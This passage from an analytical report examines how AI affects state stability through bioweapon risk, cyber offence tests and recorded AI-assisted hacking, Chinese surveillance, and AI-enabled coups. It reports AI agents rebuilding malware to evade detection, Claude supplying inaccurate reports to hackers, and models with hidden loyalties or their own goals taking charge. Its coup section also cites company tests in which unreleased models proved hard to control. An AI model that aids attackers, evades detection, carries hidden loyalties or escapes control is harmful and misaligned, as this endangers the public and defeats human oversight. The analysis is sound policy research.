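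The argument's step from vulnerability to policing is also rather hasty. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defence. Governments could stop many lone attackers by denying them information and materials, but would have to deter most state programmes. Better vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would reduce the harm from attacks that got through. These measures restrict a few suppliers and laboratories rather than putting whole populations under surveillance. They would fail in the world of Bostrom's first step, where the weapon is cheap and no defence exists, but the trials provide no evidence that we live in that world yet.

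### Rare attacks and the response to them

In its conflict data, UCDP counts killings as one-sided violence only when a government or organised group commits them, so a lone attacker could kill a million people without adding to that category.

Even a small chance of a severe outbreak can mean many expected deaths. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and 0.2 percent among those who answered again after seeing the Active Site result. If such an outbreak killed 15 million people, roughly the World Health Organization's estimate for the first two years of Covid-19, a 0.2 percent chance would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year.

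When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. On the same assumption, that increase amounts to 60,000 expected deaths a year, nearly two-thirds of the toll of Russia's war with Ukraine in 2025. But a quarter of the forecasters had put the original risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter at 1 percent or more. Those two figures correspond to 750 and 150,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate depends mostly on which forecaster one chooses.

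Even a terrible outbreak might not bring governments down. Covid-19 closed borders and schools almost everywhere, and most states kept control of their territory. But its economic damage helped start the crisis in Sri Lanka, where crowds drove out the president in 2022. Many governments tracked people's movements during the pandemic and later stopped. An engineered disease might be far deadlier, and people would know that somebody could release another, which is a reason to expect such controls to last longer.

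Japan's response to the subway attack was restrained. A government commission declined in 1997 to outlaw Aum under the country's anti-subversion law, and parliament passed a law putting the sect and similar groups under surveillance only in 1999. The United States expanded surveillance much more widely within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. After a biological attack with a larger toll, capable governments would probably expand surveillance as the United States did.

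Poor states could not do the same. A government that can't police its provinces can't inspect the laboratories in them, and an epidemic could take away its doctors, soldiers and tax revenue. Richer states would not leave it alone, since a disease released there could reach them within days. They might insist on inspectors or send troops, and the weak state would then lose control to foreigners instead of rebels.

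## Cyber offence: capability tests and recorded attacks

Hackers have used AI to break into real computers since at least 2025, whereas nobody is known to have used it to release a disease. The evidence on hacking therefore comes from actual attacks as well as from tests in which researchers have models break into practice networks. The tests make hacking look easier than it is, because nobody defends the practice networks. Reports of real attacks come largely from AI companies, which can describe only the attackers they catch and choose which of those to write about.

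### What models can do in tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the most detailed public tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest need some technical background, and the eight hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

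Two closed models that appeared in April 2026 brought some of the largest advances AISI has seen. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, though with so few attempts the difference between the two models could easily be chance. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best ones can now do more than these results show.

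AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, in hours of human expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow roughly threefold in a year at the first rate and sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

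A separate estimate by Lyptus Research puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the result depended heavily on how much the testers spent. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours when allowed to process two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and 10.5 hours with ten million. A government can pay for more tokens than a poor group can, so it can get more out of the same model.

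In AISI's ranges, the model starts inside the network, so the tests don't cover breaking in. The ranges also have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A central bank is much better protected than that, but a small town's water company may not be. The tests are therefore a better guide to attacks on badly defended targets, which are more common in poor countries.

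### How long the lag protects defenders

Most estimates put the best open-weight models about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking. In July 2026 AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tests differ, so these figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, called the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

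Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, are more favourable to its model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, just above two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6) and Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8). On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78. If these figures are right, open models have caught up first in finding flaws, the skill defenders need most, since they can fix a flaw without building an attack. But developers choose which results to publish, so Epoch AI's estimate is the safer guide to the overall gap.

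The lag gives defenders time to search their own systems with the best closed models before anyone can run an equally good model without supervision. How much this helps depends on how quickly they fix the weaknesses they find, since an attacker may need only one. An organisation that finds all its weaknesses on the first day and fixes a fifth of the remaining ones each month still has 26 percent of them after six months. If it fixes only a twentieth each month, it still has 74 percent.

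The lag between closed and open models also offers little protection once a software maker publishes a fix, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the developers had published them but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users remain exposed until they install the update. Most browsers update themselves within days, but hospitals and ministries can run old software for years.

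Attackers can also misuse closed models. They lose access if the company notices, but criminals steal and sell other customers' access codes, so a banned user can often return through someone else's account. Open models' lag behind closed ones therefore limits attackers only to the extent that companies can keep them out.

Cheap attacks are more useful to attackers who can accept almost any victim than to those with a specific target. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models it compared. If a $46 run succeeded against one real network in a hundred, each success would cost about $4,600. That would suit an extortionist, but a rebel who wants to shut down one particular ministry gains much less from attacking networks at random.

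### The attacks on record

Criminals could cripple much of a small state's administration before AI agents existed. In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack spread to other public bodies, and the main tax and customs systems stayed offline for about two months. Officials processed imports on paper, and some teachers went unpaid. Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and urged Costa Ricans to protest until their government paid. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. Weeks later a second gang, Hive, attacked the public health service, which had to cancel appointments.

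The ransomware group Conti had dozens of staff, and AI can now do some of their work. In August 2025 Anthropic described a single criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000.

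Three months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes listed passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

#### The cases of 2026

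Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a much wider range of attackers that the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026. The most capable appears to have been a Russian espionage group. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Western intelligence agencies attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. When security software detected the group's tools, its AI agents rebuilt them until they were no longer detected.

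In *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots*, Tucker (2026) listed hacking, drones and fake news among Russia's uses of American models, and criticised the Trump administration for ignoring the companies' warnings. Euronews published *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) five days later. Both articles came out within a week of Anthropic's report, so they probably describe mostly the same events and should not count as independent evidence. Some of the Russian activity supported a sitting government. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to write radio propaganda for the president's side and track opposition politicians.

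The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and obtained data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but did not succeed.

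A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then built a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic believes one person built all of it. This is the closest case to domestic political conflict, but the victims were parties and their supporters, not a government.

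Some attackers are hard to classify. Anthropic traced one campaign against about fifty organizations to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but their most direct hacking targeted Chinese companies. ThePrint reported in December 2025 that Paper Werewolf, a group suspected of pro-Ukrainian sympathies, had used AI against Russian defence firms, and that its link to any state was an open question. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, a rare recorded case of attackers not using a closed model.

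| Attacker | AI-assisted cases, 2025–26 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| States, known or suspected | Chinese group (2025); Russian group (2026) | Stolen government data and drone technology |
| Criminals | Lone extortionist (2025); ShinyHunters affiliates and the attacker of AI companies (2026) | Stolen customer data, ransom demands |
| Domestic political groups | French-speaking activist (2026) | Exposure of a movement's supporters |
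| Insurgents | None | None |
| Unclear | Changsha group; Paper Werewolf; attackers of Taiwan's government | Mostly spying |

Insurgents may be missing from these reports because they make little use of AI for hacking, or because nobody has caught them doing so. Anthropic picked its most notable cases and says they are not typical. As Martin points out, it gives no figures for misuse as a whole. Nobody can therefore work out from the reports what share of AI-assisted attacks comes from criminals or from states, or whether either share is growing.

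Anthropic concludes that AI has levelled the playing field between criminals and states, since both now run large campaigns with similar methods. The cases support this in part, because a single activist or criminal can now attack dozens of organizations, which used to take a team. But everyone in the report used Anthropic's models, so some similarity was to be expected. A state that runs its own models on its own computers would not appear in Anthropic's records. Despite the similar methods, the Russian group stole military technology useful in a war, while the criminals mostly stole things they could sell.

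Anthropic says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and many began with stolen credentials or software that the victim had not updated. AI had made the attacks cheaper and faster, but because their methods were mostly familiar, ordinary precautions would probably still stop many of them.

### Slow repairs and early access

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests mainly on how slowly defenders fix flaws. An intruder can get in through any one of the thousands of machines a government has to maintain, some of them run by contractors or by offices with no security staff. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal investment by both sides eventually favours the defender, but only if the defender fixes the flaws it finds. A ministry with two technicians may be no safer after receiving a list of 500 flaws.

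Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems openly and before anyone else. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for errors in a test copy of its own research platform, with access that an outsider would have had to break in to get. It found and fixed several real problems.

Developers can also give defenders better tools than the public gets. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against hacking, while cybersecurity organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic found no cyberattacks involving Fable or any Mythos-class model in the cases it reported in September. That is encouraging, but those models were available for only part of the period the report covers, and it would not include attackers who escaped detection.

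Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restrictions of this kind no longer served a purpose because freely available models had caught up. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that week that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. Uren's conclusion goes too far if open models are still six months behind, since a good security team can do a lot in six months. But each restriction works only until open models reach the same level. Z.ai gave selected security firms early access to GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which is less time than many large organisations would need just to test an update.

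The benefits of early access are also likely to be uneven. A large American bank can apply for a restricted model and has engineers to act on what it finds, while a provincial tax office in a poor country may not know it exists. If AI improves both attack and defence, well-run states will probably become harder to hack and badly run ones easier, much as the New Atlantis essay predicted for drones.

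### The dispute over cryptography

An argument over encryption in December 2026 showed how far a powerful government could control the spread of a dangerous ability. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

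VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking service, about their progress. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement announced no pause. According to the statement, the companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening the safeguards on their models.

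Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the research. Pausing it would leave less to steal, but defenders might then know less about what needs replacing. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, opposes slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argues that testing codes makes them stronger and that halting legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

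The American government was unusually well placed to exercise control, because only a few companies had the ability, all of them were American, and they had come forward themselves. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would mean it has more influence over the strongest systems than the public knew. It has no such influence over a laboratory in Beijing or over weights that people have already downloaded.

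Control may therefore delay this by only months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. According to VandeHei, the private talks with the government began in summer 2026. An open model six or seven months behind would reach the same level in early 2027, before the two companies finish. The real gap is probably longer, because the published estimates compare open models with closed ones already on sale.

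Having the model might not be enough to break the encryption. If doing so also takes a vast amount of computing, the first to manage it will be the United States, China or a company with comparable data centres, and few armed groups could follow. Intelligence agencies have also been storing other countries' encrypted messages for years, hoping to read them later. The most serious cyber capability in this record would therefore shift power mainly between states, at least until somebody found a method that needed less computing.

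### Could a cyberattack bring down a government?

No government is known to have lost power because of a cyberattack. In 2015 Russian hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2022 Iranian hackers shut down many of Albania's online public services, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. The Cyber Partisans, a group of exiled Belarusians, stole police and passport records in 2021 and disrupted the state railway in 2022, but President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in office. None of these attacks relied on AI agents.

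Costa Rica's government also survived, and it never paid Conti. It lost part of its ability to collect taxes, but only for a couple of months, and people could blame foreign criminals for the damage. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it had no soldiers who might mutiny over missing wages. Two months without pay would be far more dangerous in a country where officers are already restless.

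Costa Rica's emergency does not count as destabilization from within as defined here, because Conti's core members were abroad, though Chaves alleged that the group had helpers in the country. No state gained lasting influence over Costa Rica either. Foreign criminals can use the internet to damage a state without joining its politics or serving another government, and a comparison limited to internal instability and power shifts between states misses that harm.

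Failing services can help bring down a government. The protests in Madagascar in 2025 began over water and power cuts and ended in a coup, but the shortages had gone on for years and people blamed the government for them. To have a similar effect, hackers would have to keep services down for a long time or strike when a crisis had already begun. AI could make repeated attacks cheaper, so a government might face a new one before it had recovered from the last. If a government takes 60 days to restore its systems and a serious attack succeeds once every two years, those systems are down about 8 percent of the time. With three such attacks a year, evenly spaced, they are down 49 percent of the time.

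A state in that position could still govern partly on paper, as Costa Rica did. Many poor states already do, which gives them some protection because hackers cannot shut down a paper tax register. The most exposed countries may be those that have put their services online quickly without hiring people to protect them.

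## Surveillance and automated force in the hands of rulers

Putting public services online exposes a government to hackers, but it also gives the police records of where people live, travel and spend money. AI can search those records far faster than clerks. If this surveillance helps rulers more than cheap drones and hacking tools help their opponents, governments will become harder to overthrow. That possibility is the strongest alternative to the claim that AI will destabilize states from within.

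Close surveillance used to take so many people that few dictators could afford it. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees and at least 500,000 informants, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. The country had about 16 million people, so at least one in 27 was a Stasi employee or informant.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

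*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. It matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition systems in each prefecture, the level of government between province and county. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 incidents, led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

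It is harder to tell whether the systems worked. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder help to predict whether a particular prefecture will join in. They asked whether weather that favours unrest mattered less where the police already had more AI:

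$$\text{Unrest}=\beta_1\,\text{AI}+\beta_2\,\text{Weather}+\beta_3\,(\text{AI}\times\text{Weather})+\dots$$

"AI" is the stock of police AI systems up to the previous quarter, "Weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and all variables are measured in standard deviations. The estimates are about 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. A one-unit increase in Weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and by 0.69 in one with a stock one unit larger, a reduction of a quarter. AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run prefectures. Cameras alone made no difference, but cameras and AI together cut the effect of the weather by more than half.

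The estimate is less certain than it sounds. β₃ is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions. In average weather, prefectures that had built up both cameras and AI had more unrest than before, perhaps because police bought most where discontent was growing. The fitted equation predicts less unrest for them only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than average. Censorship also makes news reports a less reliable source, although the results were similar for protests and for milder events that censors presumably care less about. Beraja and colleagues don't think that China's stability rests mainly on AI so far.

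They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and assigned more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrol. So AI can already replace some of the people a ruler depends on, though patrol officers are easier to do without than loyal soldiers.

### Arrests instead of welfare

Better information may also change how a dictator keeps order. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, starts from the problem that people hide their opinions from a government they fear. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everybody fairly content, with pensions, clinics and schools. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

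Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the watch list booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Counties got the system at different times, so Xu compared changes in counties that had it with changes in those without it.

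Spending on public security rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties with the first phase of the system, depending on the statistical method, while spending on welfare and other public goods suffered. In a later phase, 660 counties piloted networks of street cameras. On average, each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties did, which nearly doubled the usual number but added only about 66 people a year across all the pilot counties. The true figure must be higher, since Xu's list has only 4,531 detentions in all of China over twelve years.

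By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean surveillance had worked, or that people had learned to hide, which would mean it had stopped working. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Neither study shows whether the Communist Party became less likely to lose power, because it never came close to losing it in those years. They measure protests and arrests, which are several steps short of a revolution. Xu's result also suggests that a government that cuts welfare because it can find its enemies will face more discontented people if its surveillance system ever fails.

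### Language models and exports

Most of this equipment is older than language models, which can read messages as well as match faces. *The Party's AI* (2025), from ASPI, an Australian research institute partly funded by the country's defence department, describes how Chinese authorities use such models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent early. StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery* reports that the researchers also tested Chinese models with 200 images and found that the models censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text. Other systems find and delete posts within seconds. This is good evidence that the Chinese state has adopted the technology, but outsiders cannot easily check how much dissent it prevents. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, a summary from the same institute, uses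 the findings to argue for regulation.

China also still relies on people to visit homes in person. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

Chinese companies sell these systems abroad, and *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance. Repression at home seems to help the exporters. Beraja and colleagues found that a firm became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. They identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. But their records also include a German company selling to China and an Israeli one selling to Brazil, and the political scientist Viola Rothschild cites reporting on Russia's own surveillance industry.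 Democracies also buy surveillance technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on material ranging from Xinjiang to live facial recognition by British police.

Exports of surveillance systems bear on the prediction that AI will weaken fragile states and strengthen capable ones. A poor government can buy in a year a system it could not have developed in twenty, which shortens its adoption lag. But it can't buy honest police officers or a presence in distant provinces in the same way, so the cameras may protect little beyond the capital. Exports may also shift power between states. If a country's police can't work without updates from a Chinese company, China gains a new way to put pressure on that government.

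### Populations that rose anyway

East Germany collapsed despite the Stasi's surveillance. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces were there in large numbers and knew what to expect, but they did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Police later traced some of the protesters through their phones. But within weeks the government gave up most of its lockdown policy, so it restored calm through both arrests and concessions.

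Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh fell in 2024 even though it could intercept calls and messages. During the protests that July, it shut down the internet while security forces killed hundreds of people. Hasina fled on 5 August, after the army decided that its soldiers would not fire on the crowds.

These cases suggest that knowing about a revolt is of limited use to a ruler whose soldiers will not act. They don't show that surveillance fails in general, because protests that police prevent leave little trace.

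Surveillance can even encourage protest. *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, presents a theoretical model in which people are frightened because they expect a well-informed government to repress more. But surveillance also produces information about how good or bad the existing order is. If citizens have public information too, surveillance can help them coordinate, even when they had no particular wish to act together.

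Surveillance systems also produce false alarms. Suppose a city of ten million contains 1,000 people who would organise a revolt, and a system flags 99 percent of them but also 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag 990 organisers and almost 100,000 others. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they will turn harmless people into enemies. If they make the system less sensitive, they will miss more organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but describes China as swinging between tight control and abrupt loosening. Rulers may therefore rely partly on bluff, letting people believe that the system sees everything. Better models would reduce the errors, but a plan that someone keeps entirely to themselves leaves no data to find.

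### The argument about coups

Automated force might remove the weakness that brought down Hasina. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power, or keep it illegally, have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials.
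2. Those others can refuse, leak the plan or change sides, and this stops many attempts.
3. AI could eventually do much of their work, in government offices and with weapons.
4. A few people might control the AI systems that do it.
5. A small group could therefore take or keep power with very little help.

South Korea offers recent evidence for the second step. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Machines that followed his orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

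A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If it needs 100 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI did the work of 90 of them, that chance would rise to about 82 percent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people might gain control. A head of government could make government and military AI systems obey him personally instead of the law. Someone involved in building a system, such as a company executive or a foreign agent, could give it a hidden loyalty that its users would not notice until it acted. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself, which would give it an advantage in planning and hacking that no opponent could match.

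#### Objections to the coup argument

The third step is still a forecast. People fly nearly all the armed drones on record, and no army is known to have robots that could take and hold a ministry. Officers would also have to hand authority to machines before anyone could misuse it, and they have good reasons not to. Competition with a foreign rival might still persuade them if human crews became too slow to survive a war. Competition between states would then make coups within them easier.

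Automated armies also need maintenance. Technicians, fuel suppliers and power-station workers could all stop one, so they would have to be loyal or replaceable. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay about robot soldiers, argues that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel the people living there. Another replies that legitimacy will matter less once robots do the mining and manufacturing. The two largely agree about how this would work, but disagree about whether a ruler would still need anything from the population and how much killing he would accept.

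Rulers who fear coups have long divided their forces among an army, a guard and a secret police so that none can take over alone. They could do the same with AI by giving each force a system from a different supplier. If every force used the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model would affect all of them at once, so buying from several companies may be one of the cheaper protections against a coup.

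Legislatures could also require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and could let outside inspectors test it for hidden loyalties. Such rules are most useful early, because a leader whom the courts can no longer restrain could order engineers to remove the safeguards, although he would then depend on those engineers to keep quiet.

A plotter might also lose control of the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people check it at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, the coup may put it in charge instead of the plotter. This risk would deter a prudent plotter, but not everyone who attempts a coup is prudent.

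### Did mass armies give people power?

The first step of the coup argument is often part of a larger story, in which ordinary people won political rights because rulers needed them as soldiers. If that story is right, replacing soldiers with machines would endanger democracy even if nobody plotted a coup. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) set out to explain the size of armies, but the figures they collected also help to test this story.

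Onorato and colleagues studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared army sizes in 443 country-years of war. They attribute mass armies to the railway. Earlier armies had to live off the land, so one of several million would have starved. Wartime armies were on average about two million men larger after 1859, when France first made serious military use of trains. The share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points, from a norm of under 2 percent. After 1970, when precise long-range missiles were becoming available, mobilisation fell back to roughly its earlier level, though the great powers fought few wars in that period. They found no significant change after the French Revolution of 1789, which is usually considered the start of the citizen army.

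Great powers depended on huge numbers of soldiers for little more than a century. If military service had been the main source of popular power, democracy should have retreated once armies shrank. Instead, dictatorships fell across southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe between 1974 and the early 1990s. Mass armies also fought for Hitler and Stalin. Onorato and colleagues note that mobilisation has often come with more equal rights, but equal rights need not mean democracy. The Chinese communists, for example, broke the privileges of landlords while raising an army.

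In the seventeenth century, some rulers could avoid relying on their own subjects to fight by hiring foreigners. Foreign soldiers made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War, and about half of the Dutch army. The Dutch Republic did not become a tyranny as a result. Wealthy townspeople had much of the power there, and their taxes and loans paid for the soldiers. This suggests that paying for the state can protect people's influence when they no longer fight for it. That makes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* more troubling, because AI that did most of the work would weaken the influence of taxpayers as well as soldiers.

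The narrower version of the first premise is better supported. Armies have become smaller since 1970, but even a small professional army is made up of people who can refuse to shoot. Machines that shoot in their place would be unprecedented in these four centuries of data.

### AI companies as domestic powers

Only people working for private companies now have access to the strongest AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models inside the companies,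 while others want to stop training new ones.

Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also means that only a few executives and their staff can use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

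These companies are some way from being able to overthrow a government. They have no soldiers, and they depend on electricity, imported chips and the protection of the courts. The American government could also ask them to pause their work on cryptography, as it did in 2026. A partnership between a president and an AI company is more worrying than a company acting alone, because the president commands the armed forces, the company has the best models, and a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe might need both.

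The employees are a check. More than two dozen people talked to a journalist, and leaks like that make conspiracies hard. But if AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what the strongest models can do. Mills also reports that the companies have found these models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. That supports the objection that a plotter might not stay in charge, though it is not a reassuring reason to expect fewer coups.

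*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers of rapid progress. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best models. This would make such a takeover less likely, but it could give more criminals and armed groups the tools for attacks. Restricting access would make those attacks harder but a takeover more likely, so a government that considers only one of these dangers will probably make the other worse.

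### A durable ruler and an overthrown constitution

Writers on AI and dictatorship often conflate two outcomes: a ruler who already holds power becomes harder to remove, or a leader or small group breaks a constitution that had limited them. Both concentrate power, but the first is evidence against the claim that AI destabilizes states from within, while the second is evidence for it. The studies of Chinese surveillance all concern the first.

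In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru sent troops to close Congress. Elected members of the government lost office by force, and nobody could enforce the constitution against him. This was destabilization from within, although the president stayed in office. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires an attempt to unseat the executive, so a tally based on it would miss this case. AI-enabled coups would include events like this as well as plots against a sitting leader. A president who weakens the courts by legal means and then spies on his critics is harder to classify. As long as nobody loses office by force and the laws still operate, his case counts as durable rule rather than destabilization.

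The two effects could largely cancel out in a count of governments overthrown. Suppose, for illustration, that AI lowers the yearly chance of overthrow in each of 60 autocracies from 4 to 3 percent. That would mean 0.6 fewer overthrows a year. If AI also raised the yearly chance of a coup from above in each of 90 democracies from 0.5 to 1 percent, that would add 0.45 a year. The total would hardly change, but power would become more concentrated in both groups of countries.

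## Indicators of how AI is changing power between states

Power can shift between states without affecting counts of violence, so measuring these shifts requires separate indicators. Researchers who study them mostly count inputs such as chips, models, money and weapons, which are easier to measure than influence over other governments.

### Chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest figures on computing power, using customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. The American lead is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China's share of the chips themselves is higher than its share of computing power,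 at about 18 percent, but many of them are weaker models.

Segal's older shares, 75 and 15 percent, match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only the large clusters its researchers could identify. The drop from 15 to 10 percent therefore does not show that China's actual share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

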